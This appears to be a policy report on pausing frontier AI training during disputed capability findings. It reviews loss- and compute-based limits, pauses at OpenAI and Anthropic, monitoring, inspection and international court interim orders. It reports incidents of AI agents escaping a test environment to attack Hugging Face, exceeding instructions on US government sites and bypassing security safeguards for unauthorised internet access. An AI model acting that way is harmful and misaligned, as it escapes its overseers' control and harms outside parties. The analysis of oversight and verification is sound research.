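OpenAI's o1 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher, a gain that would have taken about a year at Anthropic's earlier rate of progress. OpenAI released the two models only seven months apart. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. A limit based on loss can also be too strict, as it would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

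Pachocki proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees two further problems with basing such limits on loss. First, a developer could evade the limit with almost no downside by changing its training mix so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. Second, a limit would encourage a shift to reinforcement learning, which may make models less safe. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

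A complete ban on pretraining avoids the problem of manipulated loss figures, but it does not solve the problem of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

A pretraining freeze would probably prevent more gains now than in 2024 or 2025. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of its gains in that period came from post-training. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Freezing both pretraining and post-training would be safer than betting on which will contribute more next year.

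### No post-training

A ban on post-training blocks the kind of training that made o1 outperform GPT-4o. But if the ban allows pretraining, the joint laboratory could finish the remaining 40% of its run and have a stronger model ready for reinforcement learning on the day the freeze ends.

The laboratory could also get better results from the existing checkpoint without training it, by letting it use more tokens or giving it a better scaffold. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of pretraining would miss "reasoning" at the time of use. A ban on all training also misses it.

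A complete ban on reinforcement learning would also hinder safety work, because developers use this method to make models honest and harmless as well as better at science and coding. The ban would prevent the laboratory from training the disputed model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, for example. The agreement could allow such training if the panel approves each run and tests the checkpoint before and after it.

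### A cap on computing

A cap on computing limits both kinds of training, but less so as methods improve. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, a fixed cap allows 1.56 times as much effective training on day 90 as on day one. Preventing any increase would require lowering the cap to 64% of its starting level by day 90 and 41% by day 180.

The size of individual training runs may not be the best thing to limit. Kaplan reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at that level would not have restricted those models.

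Westover and Sheffield would instead limit the total computing a company uses to improve capabilities, which would also slow the search for better methods. Companies would then try to relabel capabilities work as something else, so Westover and Sheffield want the limit defined so that it still slows progress despite the relabeling. They are not worried about activities that use little computing. But in a short dispute, a company might need only a few small experiments to test an important idea.

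### No use in AI research, and Amodei's waiting period

Among the partial freezes, a ban on using the disputed model in AI research most directly targets gains that a later ruling cannot undo. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a version with a fixed end date, a "speed limit" that is one of its five principles for legislation. Under this limit, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to help improve future frontier models during a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

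Anthropic has voluntarily adopted two restrictions. It is delaying its next pretraining run by six weeks, and for the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use the model immediately. Amodei describes the steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

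Lifland thinks the idea is promising but the proposed period is too short. His group projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For the 14-day wait, it projects delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous because they require the rule to start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement to a model.

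Amodei's text covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could release a series of modest updates and argue that none qualifies. Someone would have to decide whether the company was right, and the waiting period would also lead to contested findings.

The period also starts too late for a dispute like the joint laboratory's. Amodei would start it when training ends, but the laboratory's checkpoint is only 60% of the way through its run. Anthropic's version would not stop the laboratory from using the checkpoint in its own research during the dispute. Even if a 14-day wait began on the first day of a 90-day hearing, it would end 76 days before the hearing did. Under an interim rule, the ban should begin with the finding and last until the ruling.

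One advantage of a fixed wait over a rule that depends on a finding is that nobody has to prove danger before the wait starts. Lifland doubts that governments can avoid disputed judgments about whether to block training or release while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A waiting period for every new model would require fewer such judgments.

It is hard to know how much capability such a ban would hold back. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, then without that help the company would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 1.9 times, and would gain 4.5 index points in 90 days instead of 7.3. A ban on one new model would prevent only part of that 2.8-point gain, because researchers would go back to its predecessor. The ban would matter more if the new model could do research that its predecessor could not. METR found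 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon.

### No wider release

A ban on wider release stops the most obvious irreversible step, the spread of the weights. It also keeps the model's abilities from customers, including those who would misuse them, but it does not slow the developer.

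A company can advance a long way without releasing anything. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A release ban is therefore a sensible minimum for every contested finding, but on its own it suits a dispute about misuse better than one about a model that speeds up AI research.

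### What each freeze costs

The cheapest freezes tend to allow the most capability gains. A laboratory that stops pretraining can move its chips to reinforcement learning, which keeps them in use but also keeps raising capabilities. The freeze in the decision-theory example cost 30% as much as a halt and prevented 80% of the lasting loss. A pretraining freeze could easily cost that little, but it would be unlikely to prevent 80% of the loss while capabilities kept rising.

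A ban on both kinds of training leaves more chips free. The panel's tests and safety research may not use tens of thousands of chips for 90 days, so the agreement might let member states rent the rest for uses such as weather forecasting or medical research.

A ban on using the model in research would make the work take longer. Kwa argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This is his own view, and others at METR disagree. It also assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. If he is roughly right, a ban on all AI help would slow research greatly, and researchers would be tempted to break it. A ban on one model would slow research much less. A release ban costs a commercial developer revenue, but the joint laboratory has no customers.

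Any freeze that works also shortens a company's lead over its rivals. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day halt could therefore eliminate a company's whole lead over an American rival, or a quarter to half of its lead over China. Rivals would also gain from anything the company had published before the halt.

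### How outsiders could check a freeze

A release ban is the easiest restriction to check because the public can see whether a model is on sale. Secret access for selected partners is harder to detect, but the laboratory's server logs should show it.

Inspectors could check a pretraining freeze by comparing job records with electricity use. A run on tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide from someone inside the building. Loss figures would be less useful, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. If the panel wants to use them, it should measure loss itself on a secret set of text.

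Post-training is harder to check from outside. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look similar to serving customers or running an evaluation. Inspectors would need to know whether the laboratory used those answers to change the weights. The simplest safeguard is to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the disputed checkpoint on the first day and allow the laboratory to load only files that match it. The laboratory could still train a hidden copy, so inspectors would also have to account for its other chips.

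Inspectors enforcing a computing cap need to know what every large group of chips is doing. Anthropic proposes that independent evaluators inside companies monitor how computing is allocated, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. This approach has not yet been shown to work in practice. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

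Inspectors could check a ban on research use by reading the model's access logs, but they would often have to guess a user's purpose, because the same request to speed up software might serve a safety experiment now and a training run later. It would be more reliable to move the weights to a separate cluster that only the panel's evaluators and named safety staff can use. Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted clusters, so the arrangement is practical.

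Inspectors should not depend on the laboratory's goodwill. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's assessment without METR's consent, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. When a finding is contested, the agreement should give inspectors a right of access, and the panel should see all their evidence even if the public cannot.

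## Pauses and contested findings at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

So far, AI companies themselves have decided what happens when someone thinks a model has crossed a capability threshold. Only one case from 2025 and 2026 comes close to a contested finding, and it does not appear to have stopped any training. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. In those cases, the company also decided when it was safe to restart.

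### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it under the July 2026 version of the policy. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The second is that the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing or other inputs.

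The disagreement began with the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. It was less sure in a private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

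In its review of 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

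The two sides soon came closer to agreeing. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

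There is no public sign that Anthropic stopped any training between August and 10 November because of this disagreement. It suspended some reinforcement learning in the summer, but that was because of incidents. In late September, about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote about METR's findings, Anthropic published a safety report on a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, with an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. It also gave METR benchmark scores for newer, unreleased models. Anthropic later disclosed that it had postponed a pretraining run due to start in November, but gave other reasons.

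In practice, Anthropic followed a continuation rule. METR began its assessment on 12 August, exactly 90 days before Anthropic said it had met the threshold, the same length as the joint laboratory's hearing. An earlier announcement might not have stopped training, since in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended that change in an interview quoted by Futurism, saying that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead.

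### Why the threshold was easy to dispute

The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. METR's team was not unanimous on its headline figure of about two.

The baseline is even more open to dispute. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its average between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR noted that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If the fastest sustained rate was 15% above METR's baseline, a speed-up of two would count as only 1.74 under the policy, and Anthropic would not have met the threshold on observed progress.

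The words "or expect", by contrast, let the company declare a crossing based on a forecast, as it did in November. It could perhaps have done the same in August, when it privately thought a factor above two was plausible. An agreement with this kind of threshold should state the baseline rate as a number and say whose forecast counts, so that the developer can't choose the month in which it crosses.

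METR also had less access than the joint laboratory's panel would have. It neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. A panel in the same position could say whether the company's figures supported the company's conclusion, but could not run a new test to settle the question.

### Safeguards for findings nobody could rule out

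Companies have dealt with uncertainty differently when the danger is that customers will misuse a model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter of the two safeguard levels it had implemented by then. A model reaches the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

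Anthropic made the decision alone. It tightened security around the model's weights and blocked a narrow range of dangerous requests. Training and nearly all use of the model continued, and Anthropic set no date for the safeguards to end.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models' Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers*. The company's best score on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

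*AI and Biological Risk* forecasts when models will reach such thresholds. It rates Anthropic's biological tests of Claude 4 and OpenAI's of GPT-5 as the most thorough published so far. If even those tests don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, precautionary ratings are likely to be common.

This approach needs no ruling, because the safeguards apply whichever side is right. They are also cheap. Suppose they cost the joint laboratory $45 million, 5% of the cost of a 90-day halt, and prevent half of the $6 billion loss. They are then worth paying for if the probability of a crossing is above about 1.5%, compared with 13% for a halt, and almost any credible finding would meet the lower figure.

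But filters on customers' requests do little about a model that misbehaves during training, or one that the laboratory uses to speed up its research. Tighter security helps more, since it also protects the weights from theft. To address the dangers from training and internal use, a precautionary rating would have to restrict what staff may do with the model, which is much more burdensome.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

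A precautionary rating can also lead to a dispute about what it requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It again said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without all the safeguards its own framework required at that level. The missing safeguards were meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving users or sabotaging their work. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

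OpenAI replied that its framework requires those safeguards only when a model combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests showed that the model lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

Both sides accepted the High rating but disagreed about whether a second condition applied and whether the model met it, so the dispute was only partly about capability. The complaint did not stop OpenAI from offering the model, and the watchdog could not force a ruling because only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. In the joint laboratory, a developer could accept that its model had crossed a threshold and still argue for months about what followed. The agreement should let the adjudicator rule on both whether a model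 has crossed a threshold and what follows if it has, and the interim rule should cover disputes over either question.

### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause had two causes. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

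The company made all the decisions itself. It first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put off its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold when it published its account on 18 August.

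OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing that met its new security requirements, but kept many other Astra jobs paused until staff had moved them to safer systems, starting with safety and alignment research. The company also ran smaller training runs to see how the models behaved before it committed to the large one. The partial freeze was designed to produce evidence, which a ban on all training would not have allowed.

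OpenAI staff reviewed each paused job separately, so the jobs restarted on different dates. The two-week halt in reinforcement learning had apparently ended by 18 August, when OpenAI described it in the past tense. METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, published its findings on 26 August, so OpenAI seems to have resumed this training without waiting for them.

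The Astra case comes closer to a threshold finding than the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, a low standard of proof. Its framework calls for a halt at the Critical level, but the company did not stop all work on Astra. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had begun releasing the model a few days earlier as GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. The release came about four weeks after the finding.

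Nobody contested the Astra finding, because the company that made the finding also wrote the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. An outside evaluator who thought four weeks was too short would have had no formal way to object.

### A thirty-minute interim rule

OpenAI also introduced an interim rule. Automated monitors now watch reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools on its more capable models. If a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

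In effect, the activity continues for 30 minutes and then halts unless someone has cleared it, so the people who want to continue must produce the evidence. OpenAI can be strict because stopping one job for an afternoon causes little disruption, and the teams who answer the alarm already have the logs. A dispute over an entire frontier run has much higher stakes, and the facts take far longer to establish.

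*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says its staff still have to carry it out. The rule therefore depends on whether they are willing to stop a run that their colleagues are waiting for. Anthropic has built a similar monitor that ends the task by itself and then alerts a person. The joint laboratory would do better to copy Anthropic's version, since the laboratory's staff might come from states on opposite sides of a dispute.

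OpenAI had earlier taken a smaller step with a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how limited internal use revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended staff access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. The pause applied to internal use, which a rule about training alone would not have covered.

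### OpenAI's second pause

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. A few hours earlier it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) instead attributes the pause to an internal model that bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. Both may have contributed.

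OpenAI again made the decision to pause itself. The pause reportedly lasted 11 days and did not affect public products. It reportedly covered training, evaluation and the use of tools on the company's most capable models, which makes it broader than the summer pause. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

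No government ordered the halt or set conditions for ending it. Donald Trump had just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI reportedly planned to abandon the affected run and start a new one. This complicates the argument that a halt is cheap because the laboratory keeps its checkpoint, since the checkpoint may not be worth keeping if the problem lies in what the model has learned. If the joint laboratory's run takes 225 days at $10 million a day, abandoning it at 60% completion would waste $1.35 billion, on top of the $0.9 billion for a 90-day halt.

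That loss should not count against the interim rule, however. A developer that finds a serious fault in a model would have to discard it eventually, and stopping early means discarding less work. At $10 million a day, training for another 90 days before scrapping the run would waste a further $900 million. A developer that has its own doubts about a model therefore has good reason to stop during a dispute, even if it rejects the finding.

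### Anthropic's freeze of some training environments

Anthropic paused some AI training over the summer after several incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. The company did not reveal the pause until the beginning of September (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. For several weeks, it also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments for those models. Its product teams paused new features while about 150 engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy, and some pretraining researchers moved to safeguards. These pauses did not cover all training, and the business continued to operate. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating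 loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion.

By September most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Such criteria are a better restart condition than general confidence because an outsider could in principle check whether a team had met them, although Anthropic both wrote the criteria and judged the results.

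The delay in disclosure also matters because it kept the public, and presumably OpenAI, from knowing that one of the leading companies had stopped some of its work. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By then Anthropic had already suspended part of its own training, and may not yet have resumed it.

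Under Geoffrey Irving's plan, a company pauses, then resumes if its rivals don't follow. The company therefore needs a way to find out what its rivals are doing. In August 2026, OpenAI could have concluded that Anthropic had not paused, when Anthropic had partly paused for its own reasons. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, welcomed the pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

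### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. He said the company would use the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), more than 100 technical staff moved from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety projects.

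The decision covers the pretraining of one model and does not affect the rest of Anthropic's research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Models already on sale are also unaffected. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026). January is therefore the earliest restart date, and nobody outside the company can require a later one.

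Amodei described the delay as a way to hold Anthropic to a higher standard, and did not present it as a response to the threshold that the company said it had met on 10 November. A connection is possible, since the run was due to start that month and his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), had listed AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Anthropic may have preferred not to set a precedent for itself by deciding that crossing the threshold required a delay.

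Postponing a run is also easier than stopping one, because there is no half-trained model to store and managers can assign the chips to other work in advance. A six-week delay before a run starts may cost the developer much less than a six-week pause in the middle of it. The joint laboratory's agreement could therefore schedule a capability review before each large run.

Amodei supports binding rules of this kind. In an essay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. For Anthropic, though, he still relies on the company's own judgement, writing in the same essay that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

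### How far these cases resemble a halt imposed by an opponent

The company chose the response in every row of the table, so the table leaves that column out.

| Case | Kind of case | What stopped | What continued | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, August to November 2026 | Threshold dispute | No training, as far as is public | Training and releases | 90 days from the start of METR's assessment | Anthropic said it had met the threshold |
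| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Threshold that Anthropic could not rule out | A narrow range of uses | Training and release | No end date | Nothing specified |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Dispute over required safeguards | Nothing | Training and release | No deadline | No binding procedure |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Incident, plus an uncontested threshold finding | Some reinforcement learning and much Astra work | Smaller runs and safety research | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's own security requirements |
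| OpenAI, September 2026 | Incident | Training, evaluation and tool use on top models | Public products | Reportedly 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Incidents | Risky training environments and some tests | Other training and products | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Manual review and new monitoring |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Voluntary delay | Pretraining of one model | Other research and products | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

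These pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop important training for a few weeks and start again. Both OpenAI and Anthropic did so while racing against competitors, and both remained among the leading companies. However, none of the halts with a known length lasted close to 90 days, and the companies continued a good deal of useful work throughout, so a complete halt for a whole hearing would be a much bigger step.

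The costs are harder to establish. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored, an expense that continues after the pause. Fortune (2026) reported experts' estimates that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, about the cost of one idle day in the joint laboratory example.

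Idle time at a leading company could cost far more than the decision-theory example assumes. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, or about $54 million a day. That figure covers every use of the chips, including serving customers, so a training halt would waste only part of it. If half of the capacity stood idle, the cost would be $27 million a day, or $2.4 billion over a 90-day halt, compared with $0.9 billion in the example. With the example's other figures unchanged, the break-even probability would rise from 0.13 to about 0.29.

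The success of a voluntary pause is also limited evidence that an imposed one would work. A company pauses when it thinks the benefits, which can include a better reputation, outweigh the drawbacks. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and that each seemed eager to show that it took safety more seriously. The company also chooses when to pause, continues its most valuable work, and resumes when it is satisfied. Its engineers want the new safeguards to work because that would allow training to resume.

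A developer that thinks its opponent's finding is wrong has none of these reasons to cooperate. It would dispute which jobs the halt covered, move researchers to whatever work remained legal, and be slow with the logs if delay helped it. Nobody has yet seen how a leading laboratory behaves in that position. The nearest example is the disagreement between METR and Anthropic, but METR depended on Anthropic for access, had no power to stop anything, and agreed that the risk was low. The relative friendliness of that disagreement is therefore weak evidence about how a dispute between states would go.

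Some of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped during the summer pauses was testing, because the tests had become dangerous. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI staff said in early August that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This problem would be worse in a contested case, because a panel ruling on a cyberattack threshold would need these tests.

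If the joint laboratory had no safe place to run the tests, it would spend the first weeks of its 90-day hearing building one. A developer that benefited from delay could also cite real security concerns as a reason to postpone testing. The agreement should therefore require an isolated testing cluster, approved by all members and ready before training begins. The panel's 90 days could then start on the day of the finding.

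## Interim orders by international courts

No AI developer has had to stop a training run because an opponent demanded it, but states have often faced orders to stop building, drilling, fishing or testing weapons while judges decide whether the activity is legal. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, calls these orders provisional measures. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) and panels of arbitrators issue them too. Past cases include examples of all three interim rules, and most are old enough that we can compare the order with the final result.

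### What judges ask before they stop anything

In international courts, the disputed activity can continue after a party requests an interim order unless the judges order otherwise. The ICJ first asks whether it appears to have jurisdiction, the power to hear the case. The applicant must then show that the right it claims is plausible, that the order would protect that right, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment. According to a post on Verfassungsblog, the court has begun to apply this traditional test selectively, which makes its decisions harder to predict.

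The plausibility requirement is easy to meet. Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, stresses that plausible does not mean probable. The ICJ granted interim orders to Qatar against the United Arab Emirates and to Equatorial Guinea against France, but later dismissed Qatar's case for lack of jurisdiction and decided Equatorial Guinea's case for France. A low bar makes sense if wrongly continuing is much worse than wrongly stopping, as in the decision-theory example.

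Until 2001 it was unclear whether states had to obey these orders. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them that they could contact their consulate. Germany went to the ICJ the day before Walter's execution, and within a day the judges ordered the United States to do everything it could to postpone the execution, but Arizona carried it out anyway. In the *LaGrand* judgment of 2001, the ICJ held that its interim orders are binding and that the United States had violated this one.

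### Building at the builder's own risk

In *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991), Finland asked the ICJ to stop Denmark from building a bridge over the Great Belt, a strait between the Baltic and the open sea. Finnish shipyards made oil rigs and drill ships that were too tall to pass under it. The court unanimously refused to order a halt, because Denmark had promised that nothing would block the channel before the end of 1994 and the court expected to give judgment before then. But it warned that it might still order Denmark to modify or dismantle the bridge if it violated Finland's rights. Under what lawyers call the own-risk principle, Denmark had to decide for itself whether to delay or redesign the project in view of that possibility.

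Finland argued that the risk was not real, because every finished part of the project would make the rest harder to change. Denmark's lawyers came close to agreeing when they said that dismantling the bridge would be so burdensome that Finland could only receive money. The two countries settled in September 1992, and Denmark paid 90 million kroner and built the bridge as planned.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), Argentina asked the ICJ to halt construction of two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between the two countries. The judges refused by 14 votes to one. They saw no evidence that construction would do irreparable harm, and any pollution was at least a year away because neither mill would open sooner. Uruguay had warned that a suspension would probably kill both projects, which it described as the largest foreign investment in its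 history. The judges let Uruguay continue but wrote that it "necessarily bears all risks relating to any finding on the merits".

Those risks turned out to be small. By the final judgment in April 2010, one mill had been running for more than two years, and the company behind the other had moved its project elsewhere. The ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify Argentina and negotiate, but not its duties to protect the river. It considered a declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy and let the mill keep operating.

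Argentina had also argued that the river treaty itself automatically halted construction until the court ruled. The judges put off that question in 2006 and decided in 2010 that the treaty barred construction during the negotiations but not during the lawsuit. States that want training to stop during a hearing should therefore say so explicitly in their agreement, since judges may not infer it.

The dispute continued after the refusal. Argentine protesters blockaded bridges between the two countries, and Uruguay requested its own interim order to end the blockades. The ICJ refused that request too in January 2007, according to the law firm Marval.

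### Orders to stop

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The judges voted eight to six that, while the case was pending, France should avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on either country. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, refused to appear, and tested in the atmosphere again that summer and the next. It then announced it would move its tests underground. In December 1974 the ICJ dismissed the case because this promise had given the applicants what they wanted.

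France had therefore completed its atmospheric programme during the interim period and avoided a ruling on whether it was legal. An AI developer could try the same by finishing a disputed run and then promising never to do another. The panel should have to rule on the finished model even if the developer has already stopped training.

The *Southern Bluefin Tuna* case of 1999 is closer to a disagreement between evaluation teams. Australia, New Zealand and Japan shared a depleted fish stock, and their scientists disagreed about whether it was recovering. Japan wanted to catch extra fish as an experiment, which it said would help settle the question. ITLOS conceded that it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but it ordered a halt to the extra fishing and held each country to its last agreed quota. Japan could continue its experiment only if the others consented or if it counted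 the experimental catch against its quota.

An AI agreement could copy this last condition by letting evaluators train a disputed checkpoint further within a fixed computing budget that the panel controls.

ITLOS had decided only the interim question, and the main case went to a separate panel of arbitrators. In August 2000 the panel found that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order, ending a restriction that had lasted 343 days. In a partly similar case, the ICJ ordered Russia in 2022 to suspend its invasion of Ukraine but later found that it lacked jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims, as *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* recounts. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* argues that the order to suspend the invasion probably lapsed as a result. The members of a joint laboratory can avoid this problem by accepting their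 panel's jurisdiction in advance, including its power to decide whether a particular dispute falls under the agreement.

### Orders that stop part of the work

In 2015 Côte d'Ivoire asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to suspend all of Ghana's oil work in an area of sea that both countries claimed. The judges barred new drilling but let the existing work continue. *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (ITLOS, 2015) explains why. The judges accepted that drilling permanently changes the seabed and that no payment could restore it. But they also found that stopping work on wells Ghana had already drilled would risk large financial losses, and that neglected equipment could deteriorate and pollute the sea.

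The order also required Ghana to ensure that nobody used unpublished information from its exploration to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment. People could keep what they had learned, but the order restricted how they could use it. What researchers learn from a disputed model raises a similar problem.

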